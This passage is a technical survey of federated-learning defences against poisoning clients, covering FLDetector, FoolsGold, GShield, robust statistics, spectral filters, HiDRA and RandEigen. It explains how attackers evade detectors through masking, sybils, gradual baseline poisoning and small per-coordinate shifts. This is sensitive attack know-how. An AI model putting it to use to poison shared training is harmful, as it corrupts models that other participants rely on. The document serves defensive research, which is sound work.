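Here Hᵢ is a matrix of second derivatives, which describes how client i's gradient changes as the parameters change, averaged along the line between the two models. The server cannot compute Hᵢ without the client's data, and the matrix has d² entries, which is far too many to store for a neural network. FLDetector therefore uses one approximation, Ĥ, for all clients. It obtains Ĥ from recent changes in the shared model and in the aggregate, using a standard method called L-BFGS that never writes out the whole matrix. The predicted update is

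ĝᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t−1) + Ĥ·(wₜ − wₜ₋₁).

The prediction error is the distance ‖ĝᵢ(t) − gᵢ(t)‖. The server divides each client's error by the sum of all clients' errors in that round, then averages the result over several recent rounds to get a suspicion score. With 100 equally predictable clients, each would score 0.01.

FLDetector identifies abnormal clients by how their scores cluster, rather than by a fixed threshold. The server first applies the gap statistic, which tests whether the scores form more than one group. If they form only one, the server takes no action. Otherwise, it divides the clients into two groups, removes the group with the higher average score, and restarts training with the remaining clients. It restarts because the rounds before detection may already have damaged the model.

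The method relies on attackers' updates being inconsistent from round to round. This is plausible for an attacker who constructs each update from the other clients' updates, which change for reasons unrelated to the attacker's own data. It is less plausible for a client that merely trains on mislabelled pictures, because the wrong labels stay the same from round to round, so its updates should be about as predictable as an honest client's.

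*FLDetector* reports that its method accurately detected the malicious clients in several of the leading attacks of its time. It also proves that honest clients have lower expected scores than attackers, but only when all clients draw their data from the same distribution and the attackers reverse their updates. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that in later tests FLDetector often failed to identify the attackers accurately, and attributes this to differences between the clients' data. FLDetector also needs several updates from each client, so it can be used in a consortium of hospitals but not with phones that contribute only once.

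### Suspecting clients that are too similar

In an open federation, one attacker may register many fake clients, known as sybils. If the sybils outnumber the honest clients, they form the largest cluster, and both Auror and FLAME fail. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced FoolsGold, which reverses the usual assumption about what is abnormal by reducing the weight of clients whose updates are too similar. Sybils' updates should resemble one another because they work towards the same goal, while honest clients' updates should vary more because their data differ.

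The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent since training began, and computes the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ between the totals of clients i and j. Let vᵢ be client i's highest similarity to any other client. The basic weight is

weightᵢ = 1 − vᵢ.

Two identical sybils have a similarity of 1, so each gets a weight of 0. The server could also penalise an honest client that happens to resemble a sybil, so FoolsGold corrects the similarities. Whenever vⱼ is larger than vᵢ, the server multiplies sᵢⱼ by vᵢ/vⱼ before it computes client i's weight. Suppose an honest client's closest match is a sybil, with a similarity of 0.5, and the sybil has an identical twin. The corrected similarity is 0.5 × 0.5/1 = 0.25, so the honest client gets a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5, while the sybil's weight stays at 0. Finally, the server rescales the weights and pushes them towards 0 or 1.

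FoolsGold needs no upper limit on the number of attackers, which is unusual for a defence that has no clean data. In a later version of the work, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, Fung and colleagues report that FoolsGold did better than earlier defences against several types of sybil attack. But a lone attacker can keep its full weight because no other client is sending similar updates. Honest clients with similar data can also look like sybils.

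Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of FLAME with older defences is consistent with this weakness, though they designed FLAME and so had an interest in the outcome. FoolsGold stopped the backdoor completely on posts by different Reddit users, whose writing varies widely. On an image dataset that they divided randomly among the clients, the backdoor succeeded every time despite FoolsGold, and normal accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent, from 89.8 per cent without any defence.

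### Learning a baseline from early rounds

Attackers can influence any reference that the server computes from updates that include their own. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector that tries to avoid this by learning what is normal before the attack begins.

GShield assumes that the first few rounds, called safe rounds, contain no attackers. In each safe round, the server extracts the part of every client's gradient that belongs to the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into a choice of label. It compares the directions of these gradients, sorts the clients into two clusters, and keeps the larger and denser one. The excluded clients are supposed to be honest too, but Sameera and colleagues want to keep low-quality updates out of the baseline. The server averages the mean and standard deviation of the similarities in the accepted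 clusters over the safe rounds, which gives the baseline values μ and σ. In later rounds, it accepts client i if

|simᵢ − μ| / σ ≤ z,

where simᵢ is the client's similarity score and z is the threshold. A client can fail this test by being too similar as well as by being too different, so in principle it covers some of the cases that FoolsGold was designed for.

The threshold determines how many honest clients the server wrongly flags. If honest scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a threshold of 2 flags about 5 per cent of honest clients, and a threshold of 3 flags about 0.3 per cent. But raising the threshold also lets more attackers through. Honest scores may not follow a normal distribution, and they may change during training. Nguyen and colleagues found that honest updates become shorter in later rounds, and a baseline for similarity could also go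 out of date. Sameera and colleagues list continual updating of the baseline as future work.

They tested GShield on two network traffic datasets and two image datasets, with 50 clients, half of whom took part in each round. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the clients were malicious and mislabelled one class of examples as another. They report in their summary that GShield improved accuracy on the attacked class by 43 to 65 per cent. These figures are differences in percentage points from a single setting on one traffic dataset, CIC-Darknet2020, with 5 per cent of clients malicious and five safe rounds. The model trained with GShield correctly classified 79.5 per cent of the attacked class, compared with 14.6 to 36.2 per cent for models trained with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or FLAME. With the same settings, GShield's lead was 5 to 23 points on the other traffic dataset and 0.4 to 2.6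 points on images of clothing.

GShield's lead on the Darknet data was largest when 20 per cent of the clients were malicious. With five safe rounds, it recognised 83.2 per cent of the attacked class, while no other defence recognised more than 1.4 per cent. Some of the differences may be due to chance. For example, the trimmed mean recognised 14.6 per cent of the class with 5 per cent of clients malicious but 76.0 per cent with 10 per cent malicious, although a stronger attack should not have improved the result.

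Sameera and colleagues added attackers only after the safe rounds, so their tests of GShield do not show what happens if an attacker is present from the start and helps to define what is normal. They report the accuracy of the trained model but not how many honest clients GShield flagged.

### Uses of a verdict

Robust estimation limits the attackers' influence in each round but leaves them in the system, which *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) gives as a reason to detect and remove them. The potential gain is large, because removing every attacker would remove the part of the trimmed mean's error floor that they cause.

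Detection also identifies which client to investigate. If a consortium's server repeatedly flags the same hospital, the hospital can check its computers for an intruder, and the other members can use the scores to ask specific questions. A coordinate-wise median produces no such record, because it never scores a client as a whole.

Identifying malicious clients can still be useful after an attack has succeeded. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* proposes FLForensics, which starts from an input that the finished model has misclassified and works backwards through stored training records to find the clients responsible. In tests, the method identified clients correctly in all or nearly all cases, and on one image dataset it flagged no honest clients. A simpler version that used only the misclassified input wrongly flagged more than 10 per cent of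 the honest clients on that dataset (at least eight clients). The method requires the server to store records during training and someone to notice the misclassified input.

An abnormal score is only weak evidence of malice, however, since a faulty machine or unusual patients can produce one too.

### False alarms when attackers are rare

A detector whose error rates seem low can still flag mostly honest clients if few clients are malicious. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of the malicious clients and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It then flags 9 malicious clients and about 50 of the 990 honest ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged clients are malicious.

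The same detector looks much better when attackers are common:

| Attackers among 1,000 clients | Attackers flagged | Honest clients flagged | Share of flagged clients that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 50 | 45 | about 48 | 49% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 400 | 360 | 30 | 92% |

Researchers usually test detectors under conditions closer to the last two rows. Nguyen and colleagues made 40 per cent of the clients malicious in several of their experiments, and other studies often use 20 per cent. A high share of correct accusations in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform in a phone network where one device in a hundred is compromised. If 1 per cent of clients are malicious and the detector catches 90 per cent of them, it would have to flag fewer than 1 per cent of honest clients for most of its accusations to be correct.

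How much these errors matter depends on what the server does next. Dropping 50 honest updates from one round removes about 5 per cent of that round's data, which may be acceptable. Banning clients the first time they are flagged does much more harm. If each honest client had an independent 5 per cent chance of being flagged in every round, fewer than 8 per cent would remain after 50 rounds.

Evidence from several rounds can reduce false alarms. If the server acts only against clients flagged in three rounds out of three, and errors are independent, it catches 7 of the 10 attackers on average and is unlikely to accuse even one honest client. FLDetector averages its scores over several rounds for a similar reason. But errors are often not independent. An honest client with unusual data, such as the children's hospital, is flagged for the same reason every time, so repeating the test will add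 to the apparent evidence against it.

### The attackers that a detector misses

In the example with 1,000 clients, one of the ten attackers escapes detection. Raising the detection rate to 99 per cent would make such escapes rarer but would not limit the damage each one can do. If the server averages the roughly 940 updates it accepted, the attacker can multiply its update by 940 and shift the average by the full original update. A detector that checks only angles would not notice the scaling, so the attacker could use an even larger factor.

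In FLAME, an attacker that the filter misses can move the average by at most S/L in one round, where L is the number of accepted clients. This limit comes entirely from clipping and would be the same if the filter had caught no one else.

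## Why does a detector need a robust estimate of what is normal?

FLAME clips updates to the median length, not the average. If it used the average, attackers could raise the clipping limit by sending very long updates. The same problem arises whenever a detector computes its estimate of what is normal from updates that may be false.

### Two attackers at −100 pass the test

A common test for outliers flags every value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Suppose a server applies it to the ten clients from the earlier example, where eight honest values average 1.0 and two attackers send −100. The mean is −19.2 and the standard deviation is about 40.4. The attackers are 80.8 from the mean, which is 2.0 standard deviations, so the server accepts them. They could send −1,000,000 and still pass, because the standard deviation would grow in proportion to their distance from the mean.

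This holds for any group of identical outliers. Let a share ε of the clients send the same value, at a distance D from the honest clients, who for simplicity all agree. The mean moves εD towards the outliers, which leaves them (1 − ε)D away from it. The standard deviation is D·√(ε(1 − ε)), so each outlier's score, its distance from the mean in standard deviations, is

(1 − ε)D / (D·√(ε(1 − ε))) = √((1 − ε)/ε).

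D cancels out. Differences among the honest clients only increase the standard deviation, so this is the highest score the outliers can get. It is 9.9 when 1 per cent of clients are malicious, 4.4 at 5 per cent, 3 at 10 per cent and 2 at 20 per cent. The three-standard-deviation rule therefore cannot catch attackers who all send the same value if they make up at least a tenth of the clients. In a consortium of ten hospitals, the rule can never flag anyone, because even one outlier is a tenth of the group.

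Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give an example with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. If someone records the fourth as 63.1, its score is 1.79. The highest score in the correct data is 1.41, so the misplaced decimal point hardly stands out. (They divide by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation, which makes 1.79 the highest score that any one of five values can have.)

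### Masking and swamping

Statisticians call this effect masking. Outliers distort the estimate of what is normal so much that they no longer look abnormal. In the opposite error, swamping, the distorted estimate makes good data look abnormal.

A server can keep an attacker and remove an honest client at the same time. In the earlier example, two colluding attackers send −100 and −10.2, and the mean of all ten values is −10.2. A server that removes the two clients furthest from the mean removes the attacker at −100 and the honest client at 1.2. It keeps the attacker at −10.2, who appears the most normal because that value equals the mean. The average of the remaining eight values is about −0.4, so the model moves in the wrong direction even though the server removed as many clients as there were attackers.

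Masking also affects detectors that fit a line or a more complex model. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the brightness of 47 stars against their temperature. Most lie along a rising line, but four giant stars tilt the ordinary least-squares line so far that it slopes downwards. The giants are then no further from the line than some of the ordinary stars, so a detector that used only distances from the line would not find them.

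Masking is worse when the outliers are close together. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) found this in simulations of several statistical tests, and found that robust versions of the tests were less prone to masking. Colluding clients can send identical updates, so their outliers can be closer together than measurement errors usually are.

### Measuring from the median

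The remedy is to replace both the mean and the standard deviation. The median can replace the mean, and the usual replacement for the standard deviation is the median absolute deviation (MAD). To compute the MAD, the server finds each value's distance from the median and takes the median of those distances. Like the median, the MAD has a breakdown point of one half.

For the ten clients with two at −100, the median is 0.95 and the MAD is 0.15. Statisticians usually multiply the MAD by 1.4826, which makes it match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. The scaled MAD here is 0.22.

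| Value sent | Score from mean and standard deviation | Score from median and scaled MAD |
|---|---|---|
| −100 (both attackers) | 2.0 | 454 |
| 0.8 (lowest honest value) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1.2 (highest honest value) | 0.5 | 1.1 |

In Rousseeuw and Hubert's example, the same change raises the score of the misrecorded length from 1.79 to 1,277.5. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) describes the same effect in regression, where a robust fit stops outliers from pulling the model towards them, which makes them easier to detect.

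The MAD can also fail on updates with many zeros. If more than half of the clients send exactly the same value, the MAD is zero, and any client that sends a different value gets an infinite score. In a text model with one input per word, most clients send zero for a rare word, so a server that applied this test to each coordinate would flag every client whose user had typed that word.

### Rejecting outliers or limiting their pull

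Many people who analyse data remove outliers and average the rest. Hampel, who had introduced the breakdown point, examined such procedures in *The Breakdown Points of the Mean Combined with Some Rejection Rules* (1985). He treated rejection and averaging as a single estimator, which has a breakdown point like any other.

The breakdown point of the three-standard-deviation rule depends on whether the server applies it once or repeatedly. Suppose that 998 of 1,000 clients send values close to 1, while one attacker sends −1,000,000 and another sends −90,000. The standard deviation is about 32,000, so the server rejects −1,000,000 but accepts −90,000, and the average of the accepted values is −89. The attackers can move this average as far as they like by scaling up both numbers, so two attackers are enough to break the rule when it is applied once, however many honest clients there are.

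A second pass would catch −90,000, because the larger outlier no longer hides it. If the server repeats the test until it rejects nothing more, it withstands any share of attackers below 10 per cent, by the formula above. With the median and the MAD, a single pass is enough for any share below one half. Every accepted value then lies within a fixed number of MADs of the median, and a minority cannot move the median or the MAD arbitrarily far. *The identification of multiple outliers* compares robust methods with "outward testing" and finds that both reach the highest possible breakdown point, but that the robust methods do better in the worst case. It also gives a concrete rule based on a suggestion by Hampel.

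Statisticians have long disagreed about whether to reject outliers at all. In *Robust Statistics – How Not to Reject Outliers*, the Analytical Methods Committee of the Royal Society of Chemistry (1989) recommended that chemists instead use robust statistics, which keep outliers in the data but give them less weight. This avoids a sudden cut-off, where a client just inside the threshold has full weight and one just outside has none. It also keeps some of the information from an honest client with unusual data. The advantage of rejection is that it removes the bias a distant attacker still causes at reduced weight, as happened with the Huber loss in the ten-client example.

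Rousseeuw and Hubert favour robust methods for finding outliers but advise against deleting outliers automatically. They recommend finding out why a point is unusual, since it may be a correct observation from a different population, as the four giant stars were. A consortium of hospitals can do this, but a server that receives updates from a thousand phones has to weight each update without such an investigation.

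### Teaching the detector to accept an attack

The attackers in these examples distort the reference in the same round as their attack. If a detector learns what is normal over time, an attacker can distort its reference before the attack begins. Researchers in network security studied this problem before federated learning existed.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a detector for Abilene, an American internet backbone. The detector used five-minute averages of the traffic on 54 links. Principal component analysis (PCA) found the four directions in which these averages varied most, and the detector treated variation along them as normal. It raised an alarm when too much of a new measurement lay outside those directions.

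The attacker in their study wanted to flood a victim with traffic without setting off the alarm. In the week before the flood, the attacker sent varying amounts of extra traffic along the route it would take. This increased the variance along that route, so PCA shifted the directions it treated as normal towards it, and less of the later flood fell outside them. The detector missed 4 per cent of floods when trained on clean data, and 24 per cent when the attacker had increased traffic on the poisoned links by an average of 10 per cent.

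Rubinstein and colleagues also tested a more efficient, gradual attack called "Boiling Frog", in which the attacker increased the traffic by only 5 per cent a week. After three weeks, half of the floods escaped detection. Operators regularly retrain such a detector because normal traffic changes, and they remove any anomalies it has found before retraining it. But a detector that the attacker has already shifted slightly will classify the next small increase as normal.

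*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) proposed a defence based on robust statistics. Ordinary PCA finds directions with a large variance, which a few extreme measurements can inflate. The *Antidote* detector instead finds directions with a large median absolute deviation (MAD). It also sets its alarm threshold using a Laplace distribution, which has longer tails than the normal distribution and fitted the residual traffic better. Rubinstein and colleagues report that moderate poisoning made the original detector little better than guessing, while the robust one lost much less of its accuracy. Without poisoning, the two performed about equally well.

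GShield's fixed baseline avoids this kind of slow poisoning, but updating it continually would let a patient attacker shift it gradually, as with weekly retraining. Robust statistics can help only while false values are a minority of the values that define what is normal. They cannot protect a reference built from a client's own past updates, as in FLDetector, because an attacker who joins at the start supplies all of them.

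### How far can an attacker drag the centre?

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how much poisoning a very simple learning detector can withstand. The detector stores the mean of W past data points and accepts a new point only if it lies within a radius r of that mean. Each accepted point then changes the mean.

An attacker wants the detector to accept a point outside the radius. The best strategy is to send points that lie just inside the boundary, in the direction of the target. Each one pulls the mean a little further and moves the boundary with it. If the detector remembers every point, the pull of each new one weakens as the memory grows. After p false points and no honest ones, the shift of the mean, measured in radii, is at most

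ln(1 + p/W).

But a detector with unlimited memory adapts ever more slowly to genuine changes. If it keeps W fixed and replaces old information with new, p attack points shift the mean by p/W radii. With W = 1,000, an attacker needs 5,000 points to move the mean by five radii, compared with about 147,000 if the detector never discards old information.

Kloft and Laskov also tried removing the stored point most similar to each new one, hoping to preserve variety. The shift was still proportional to the number of false points and was faster in data with more dimensions.

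These calculations assume that the attacker sends every new point. If only a share ε of the points are false, the honest ones keep pulling the mean back, and they pull harder the further it has moved. The two forces balance, on average, at a shift of

ε/(1 − ε).

The limit is 0.11 radii when 10 per cent of the points are false and 0.25 at 20 per cent, however long the attack lasts.

This result assumes that the detector continues to accept all honest points, although the moving boundary may exclude some of them. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that resets the detector and stops it from learning if it rejects more than a share α of honest points. The limit becomes

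(ε + α(1 − ε)) / ((1 − ε)(1 − α)),

which is 0.117 radii for ε = 10 per cent and α = 0.5 per cent. In their tests they measured the rejection rate on a separate set of harmless data. A federated server has no such set, so it cannot apply this safeguard directly.

They tested the theory on real web requests and 20 classes of attack on web servers. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so the theory predicted that an attacker would need to control 5.5 to 15.2 per cent of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2 per cent, poisoning failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16. The bound is therefore accurate, but an attacker with 20 per cent of the traffic, the share of malicious clients that many federated experiments assume, could have got all 20 classes past the detector.

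### Rejection inside the robust rules

Kloft and Laskov's detector uses an ordinary mean to estimate what is normal. Its resistance to poisoning comes entirely from the detection step, which protects the mean by excluding points that fall outside a radius.

Like detectors, several robust rules reject some of their inputs. The trimmed mean rejects extreme values, and Krum rejects every client but one. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe the minimum covariance determinant, which searches for the most compact group of h data points and uses only their mean and spread. These rules reject a fixed number of inputs even in a round without attackers, while a detector with a threshold can accept every client.

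Combining detection with robust estimation can recover some of the accuracy that a robust rule gives up. In the ten-client example, the median has an error of 0.05 when the attackers send −100. If the server uses the median and the MAD only to identify the attackers, then averages the other eight updates, it gets exactly 1.0. When the attackers send 0.8 instead, no client scores above 3, so the server averages all ten values and gets 0.96, which is slightly better than the median.

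*Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (2010) describes outlier detection and robust regression as closely related but not quite identical problems. It notes that methods for finding several outliers usually alternate between detection and estimation. Filters for high-dimensional data also alternate between these two steps.

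## What changes when an update has millions of coordinates?

The median and the MAD catch outliers in a single coordinate. An update to a neural network often has millions of coordinates, and attackers can keep every one of them close to normal while moving the aggregate a long way.

### Small shifts add up

If an attacker shifts each of a vector's d coordinates by δ, the vector moves a distance of δ√d, by Pythagoras's theorem. With a million coordinates, √d is 1,000, so a shift of 0.03 in each coordinate moves the vector a distance of 30.

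Honest noise adds up in the same way and can hide such a shift. Suppose that each honest update is the true gradient plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of a million coordinates. The squared noise terms average 1 and sum to about a million, so the update's distance from the true gradient is about 1,000. This distance varies by only about 0.7 from client to client, because high and low terms largely cancel out. If an attacker adds 0.03 to every coordinate of an honestly computed update, the squared distance grows by about 30² = 900. The distance rises to about √1,000,900 ≈ 1,000.45, an increase smaller than the usual variation between honest clients.

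| What the server measures | Honest update | Shifted update |
|---|---|---|
| Average deviation in one coordinate | 0 ± 1 | 0.03 ± 1 |
| Distance from the true gradient | 1,000 ± 0.7 | 1,000.45 ± 0.7 |
| Distance from another honest update | 1,414.2 ± 1 | 1,414.5 ± 1 |
| Position along the direction of the shift | 0 ± 1 | 30 ± 1 |

A server that rejected every update more than 1,000.45 from the true gradient would discard about a quarter of the honest updates and still accept half of the malicious ones. The distances between clients, which Krum uses, are no more helpful. The measure in the last row separates honest from malicious updates completely, but the server does not know which direction to measure along.

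Attackers can do more harm than this without standing out by distance. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) point out that attackers can shift all their updates in a single direction while staying as far from the true gradient as honest updates are, at a distance of √d. In the example, each attacker sends the true gradient plus 1 in every coordinate. If 10 per cent of the clients do this, the plain mean moves by 0.1 in each coordinate, an overall distance of 100. The coordinate-wise median moves by 0.14 in each, an overall distance of 140, even with an unlimited number of clients. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the geometric median can also have an error of order ε√d.

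The coefficient κ that Allouah and colleagues use to compare rules does not show this problem. Their bound on the squared bias is κ·V, where V is the honest variance summed over all coordinates, here 1,000,000. With five attackers among 100 clients, no rule can have a κ below 0.056, and even that value allows a bias of up to 236. A bound without the factor √d has to use the variance in a single direction instead of the total.

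### Bulyan

The distance between two updates also does not show how their difference is spread over the coordinates. Suppose honest updates are about 1,000 from their average and about 1,414 from each other. If an attacker copies that average in every coordinate but one, and is off by 900 in that one, the attacker's update is √(1,000² + 900²), or about 1,345, from a typical honest update. Krum selects the attacker's update because it is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other.

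*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) describes this weakness and argues that a proof of convergence is not enough. A neural network's loss has many places where the gradient is zero, and an attacker with this much room can steer training towards a useless one. The proposed remedy, Bulyan, has two steps:

1. The server runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the chosen update each time, until it has selected n − 2f updates.
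2. In each coordinate, it averages the n − 4f selected values that are closest to their median.

The second step removes the value that is off by 900, because it is far from the others in that coordinate. This is how Bulyan limits the error in each coordinate to roughly the size of the honest noise there. Its running time is of order n²d, like Krum's.

Bulyan tolerates fewer attackers than Krum because it needs n ≥ 4f + 3, while Krum needs n ≥ 2f + 3. With 100 clients, Krum tolerates up to 48 attackers and Bulyan up to 24. With ten clients, the limits are three and one. Bulyan also uses few of the honest clients' values when f is high. With 100 clients and f = 24, it averages only four values per coordinate.

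Bulyan stops a large error in one coordinate but not small errors in all of them. If the error in each of a million coordinates can be as large as the noise in that coordinate, the Euclidean norm of the total error can be on the order of 1,000 times the noise in one coordinate. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes an attack that uses such small shifts to get past both of Bulyan's steps.

### From distances to directions

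One solution is to take a median in every direction. For each unit vector v, the server computes v·gᵢ, the position of each client along v, and takes the median of these positions. The Tukey median combines these medians into one point. For normally distributed data, its error is of order ε in any dimension. However, computing it is NP-hard, and if a version checks only a finite set of directions, the number needed grows exponentially with d.

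Diakonikolas and Kane explain how the server can avoid searching every direction. It only needs to find the attackers who move the average. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 clients are attackers, and each sends an update at a distance of 1,000 from the true gradient. If they choose random directions, their errors mostly cancel and the average moves by about 3. To move it by 100, they must all push in the same direction, which makes the updates more spread out along that direction.

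The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. If a share ε of the clients moves the average by δ along v, those clients must be δ/ε from the true value on average. They therefore contribute at least

ε·(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance along v, measured around the true value. In the example, 10 per cent of the clients move the average by 3 by shifting their updates by 30. Measured around the new average, the variance along that direction rises from 1 to 82.

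The server can find the direction of greatest variance without knowing anything about the attack. This direction is the first principal component of the updates, which is the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix, and its eigenvalue is the variance along it. The network detector for Abilene also used principal components but treated variation along them as normal, whereas here unusually large variation along one of them is the sign of an attack.

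### The spectral filter

Diakonikolas and five colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). It was one of the first two methods that could estimate a high-dimensional mean in a practical number of steps with an error that does not grow with d. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) gives a version for any data whose extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution. The usual form of the filter works as follows:

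1. Compute the average of the updates and the direction v along which their variance is greatest.
2. If that variance is below a threshold ξ, return the average and stop.
3. Otherwise, give each client the score τᵢ = (v·(gᵢ − average))².
4. Multiply each client's weight by 1 − τᵢ/τ_max, where τ_max is the highest score, and return to step 1 with the new weights.

The furthest client loses all its weight in every pass. In the example, the attackers are about 27 from the average along v and the honest clients about 3, so a typical honest client loses around 1 per cent of its weight in the first pass, while a typical attacker loses more than half. In another version, the server removes clients at random, and those further out are more likely to be removed. Honest clients will sometimes lose weight or drop out in either version, but the proofs require only that the filter removes more weight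 from attackers than from honest clients.

The threshold protects the filter from masking. A variance of 82 gives a standard deviation of about 9, so the attackers are only three standard deviations from the average and would pass the test from the earlier section. The filter instead compares 82 with the honest variance of 1. The server therefore needs an upper limit on the honest variance from some other source, such as a small set of clean data. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) reports that earlier work sets ξ between √20 (about 4.5) and 9 times that limit.

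### Why the bias does not grow with d

When the filter stops, the variance is at most ξ in every direction, including the one in which the remaining attackers have moved the average. Since moving it by δ adds about δ²/ε to the variance, δ cannot be much larger than

√(ε·ξ).

With 10 per cent of the clients malicious and ξ = 9, this limit is about 1. The coordinate-wise median had an error of 140 on the same data. The number of coordinates does not appear in the limit because the server checks the one direction that matters instead of adding up a separate error for each coordinate. The full proof also accounts for the honest clients that the filter removes, which changes the limit's constant factor but not its order.

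No algorithm can guarantee an error below order √ε if the only assumption about the honest updates is a bound on their variance. Suppose that along some direction 99 per cent of the values are 0 and 1 per cent are 10. If all of them are honest, the variance is about 1 and the correct average is 0.1, which is √0.01. If the values at 10 come from attackers, the correct average is 0. The server cannot distinguish these two cases. For normally distributed noise the smallest achievable error is lower, of order ε, and the filter comes within a logarithmic factor of it.

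The filter scores and excludes clients, as a detector does, but it uses the bias of the estimate to decide when to stop. In ordinary detection, a single missed attacker can do unlimited harm. The attackers this filter misses have too little combined effect to raise the variance above ξ, so they cannot move the average far. An attacker that behaves almost normally can remain among the clients, and the server may never identify it.

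### Computing the direction

The covariance matrix of updates with a million coordinates has a trillion entries. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that finding the top eigenvector takes about 150 seconds on one processor core when the number of coordinates, d, is 10,000, and that the time grows with d³. At that rate, it would take almost five years for a million coordinates, so practical versions of the filter use shortcuts.

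Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's DnC (2021), short for divide-and-conquer, picks a random subset of the coordinates, finds the direction of greatest variance within it, and removes the clients with the highest scores along that direction. Unlike the full filter, it does not recompute the direction after removing them. Choudhary and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this, in which one attacker sends an extreme vector in one direction while the others send less extreme vectors at right angles to it. The extreme vector determines the direction of greatest variance, and the other attackers look normal along that direction, so it would take a second pass with a recomputed direction to catch them.

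They tested the attack on 1,000 coordinates of real gradients, with 20 per cent of the vectors false. DnC removed the decoy and accepted all the other attackers, so the bias could grow without limit. They measured the bias in a single step, not the accuracy of a trained model, and used their own implementation because the original code was not available. The test still supports their conclusion that DnC lacks the filter's guarantee.

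The other shortcut is to split every update into chunks of, say, 1,000 coordinates, run the full filter on each chunk, and join the results. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* used this method, and its filters stopped the attacks known at the time.

### HiDRA

Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack called HiDRA against chunking. The attackers all send the same vector. In each chunk, they place it as far from the honest average as they can without raising the variance above ξ, so the filter has no reason to remove anyone. They move it towards zero, which leaves the aggregate with less information about the data. Their distance from the honest average in each chunk is about

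z = √((ξ − σ²) / (ε² + ε(1 − ε)²)),

where σ² is the greatest honest variance. With unit noise, 20 per cent attackers and ξ = √20, z is about 4.5 and the chunk's average moves by about 0.9. That is within the filter's guarantee. But a million coordinates make 1,000 chunks, and their errors add up by Pythagoras's theorem to 0.9 × √1,000, or about 29. The factor √d is back, because the number of chunks grows with d.

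A filter that looked at the whole vector would easily detect the attack. The attackers' updates lie a distance of 144 from the honest average in a single direction, which raises the variance along that direction from 1 to about 3,300.

Choudhary and colleagues trained small image models, with 320,000 to 1.7 million parameters, using 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Every client's data came from the same distribution. Under the HiDRA attack, accuracy with the chunked filter fell from 94 to 7 per cent on MNIST, by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and by 62 points on CIFAR-10. Older attacks had little effect on the same defence. The measured bias closely followed the predicted growth with √d.

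These attackers knew all the honest updates. When they had to estimate the honest average from their own 20 updates, accuracy fell by 86 points on MNIST, 65 on Fashion-MNIST and 26 on CIFAR-10. Fewer attackers were enough on some data. With only 5 per cent of clients malicious, Fashion-MNIST accuracy still fell by 74 points.

They also argue that the computational problem is fundamental. For certain inputs, anyone with a fast aggregator whose error does not grow with d could use it to find the direction of greatest variance almost as fast. Mathematicians have spent decades studying how to find that direction, and a faster aggregator would give them a faster method.

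This argument matters less when there are few clients. The differences between n updates and their average span at most n − 1 dimensions, so the server can find the direction of greatest variance from an n × n table of dot products between updates. This takes about n²d operations, as many as Krum. With 100 clients and a million coordinates, that is ten billion operations, or a few seconds on a modern processor. Choudhary and colleagues mention approximate methods with this running time. In their setting of 100 clients, the server did not need to use chunks.

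### RandEigen

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, propose a faster filter that works on the whole vector and needs no estimate of the honest variance. Two of them had also worked on HiDRA. Their algorithm, RandEigen, changes the spectral filter in three ways:

- It first compresses each update to about 100·ln d coordinates, or about 1,400 for a million parameters. Each new coordinate is a random weighted sum of all the old ones. This random projection preserves the distances between updates to within about 10 per cent.
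- It finds the direction of greatest variance by power iteration. The server starts with a random vector and multiplies it repeatedly by the covariance matrix, which stretches it most along that direction.
- It stops when the greatest variance barely changes from one pass to the next, instead of comparing it with ξ. It also stops after 2εn passes, or when at most (1 − 5ε)n clients remain.

The server then averages the full updates of the clients that remain. The running time is proportional to n·d, apart from logarithmic factors. Lee and colleagues call RandEigen the first aggregator with both this speed and a near-optimal limit on the bias. Choudhary and colleagues had already cited two theoretical algorithms that come close to this, but one needs a solver that they believe does not exist for large d, and the other needs extra information about the attack.

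Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen against HiDRA with 20 per cent of clients malicious. They used 100 clients for the two image datasets and 20 for SST2, in which the language model BERT classifies sentences as positive or negative. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | No attack, plain mean | HiDRA, plain mean | HiDRA, chunked filter | HiDRA, RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
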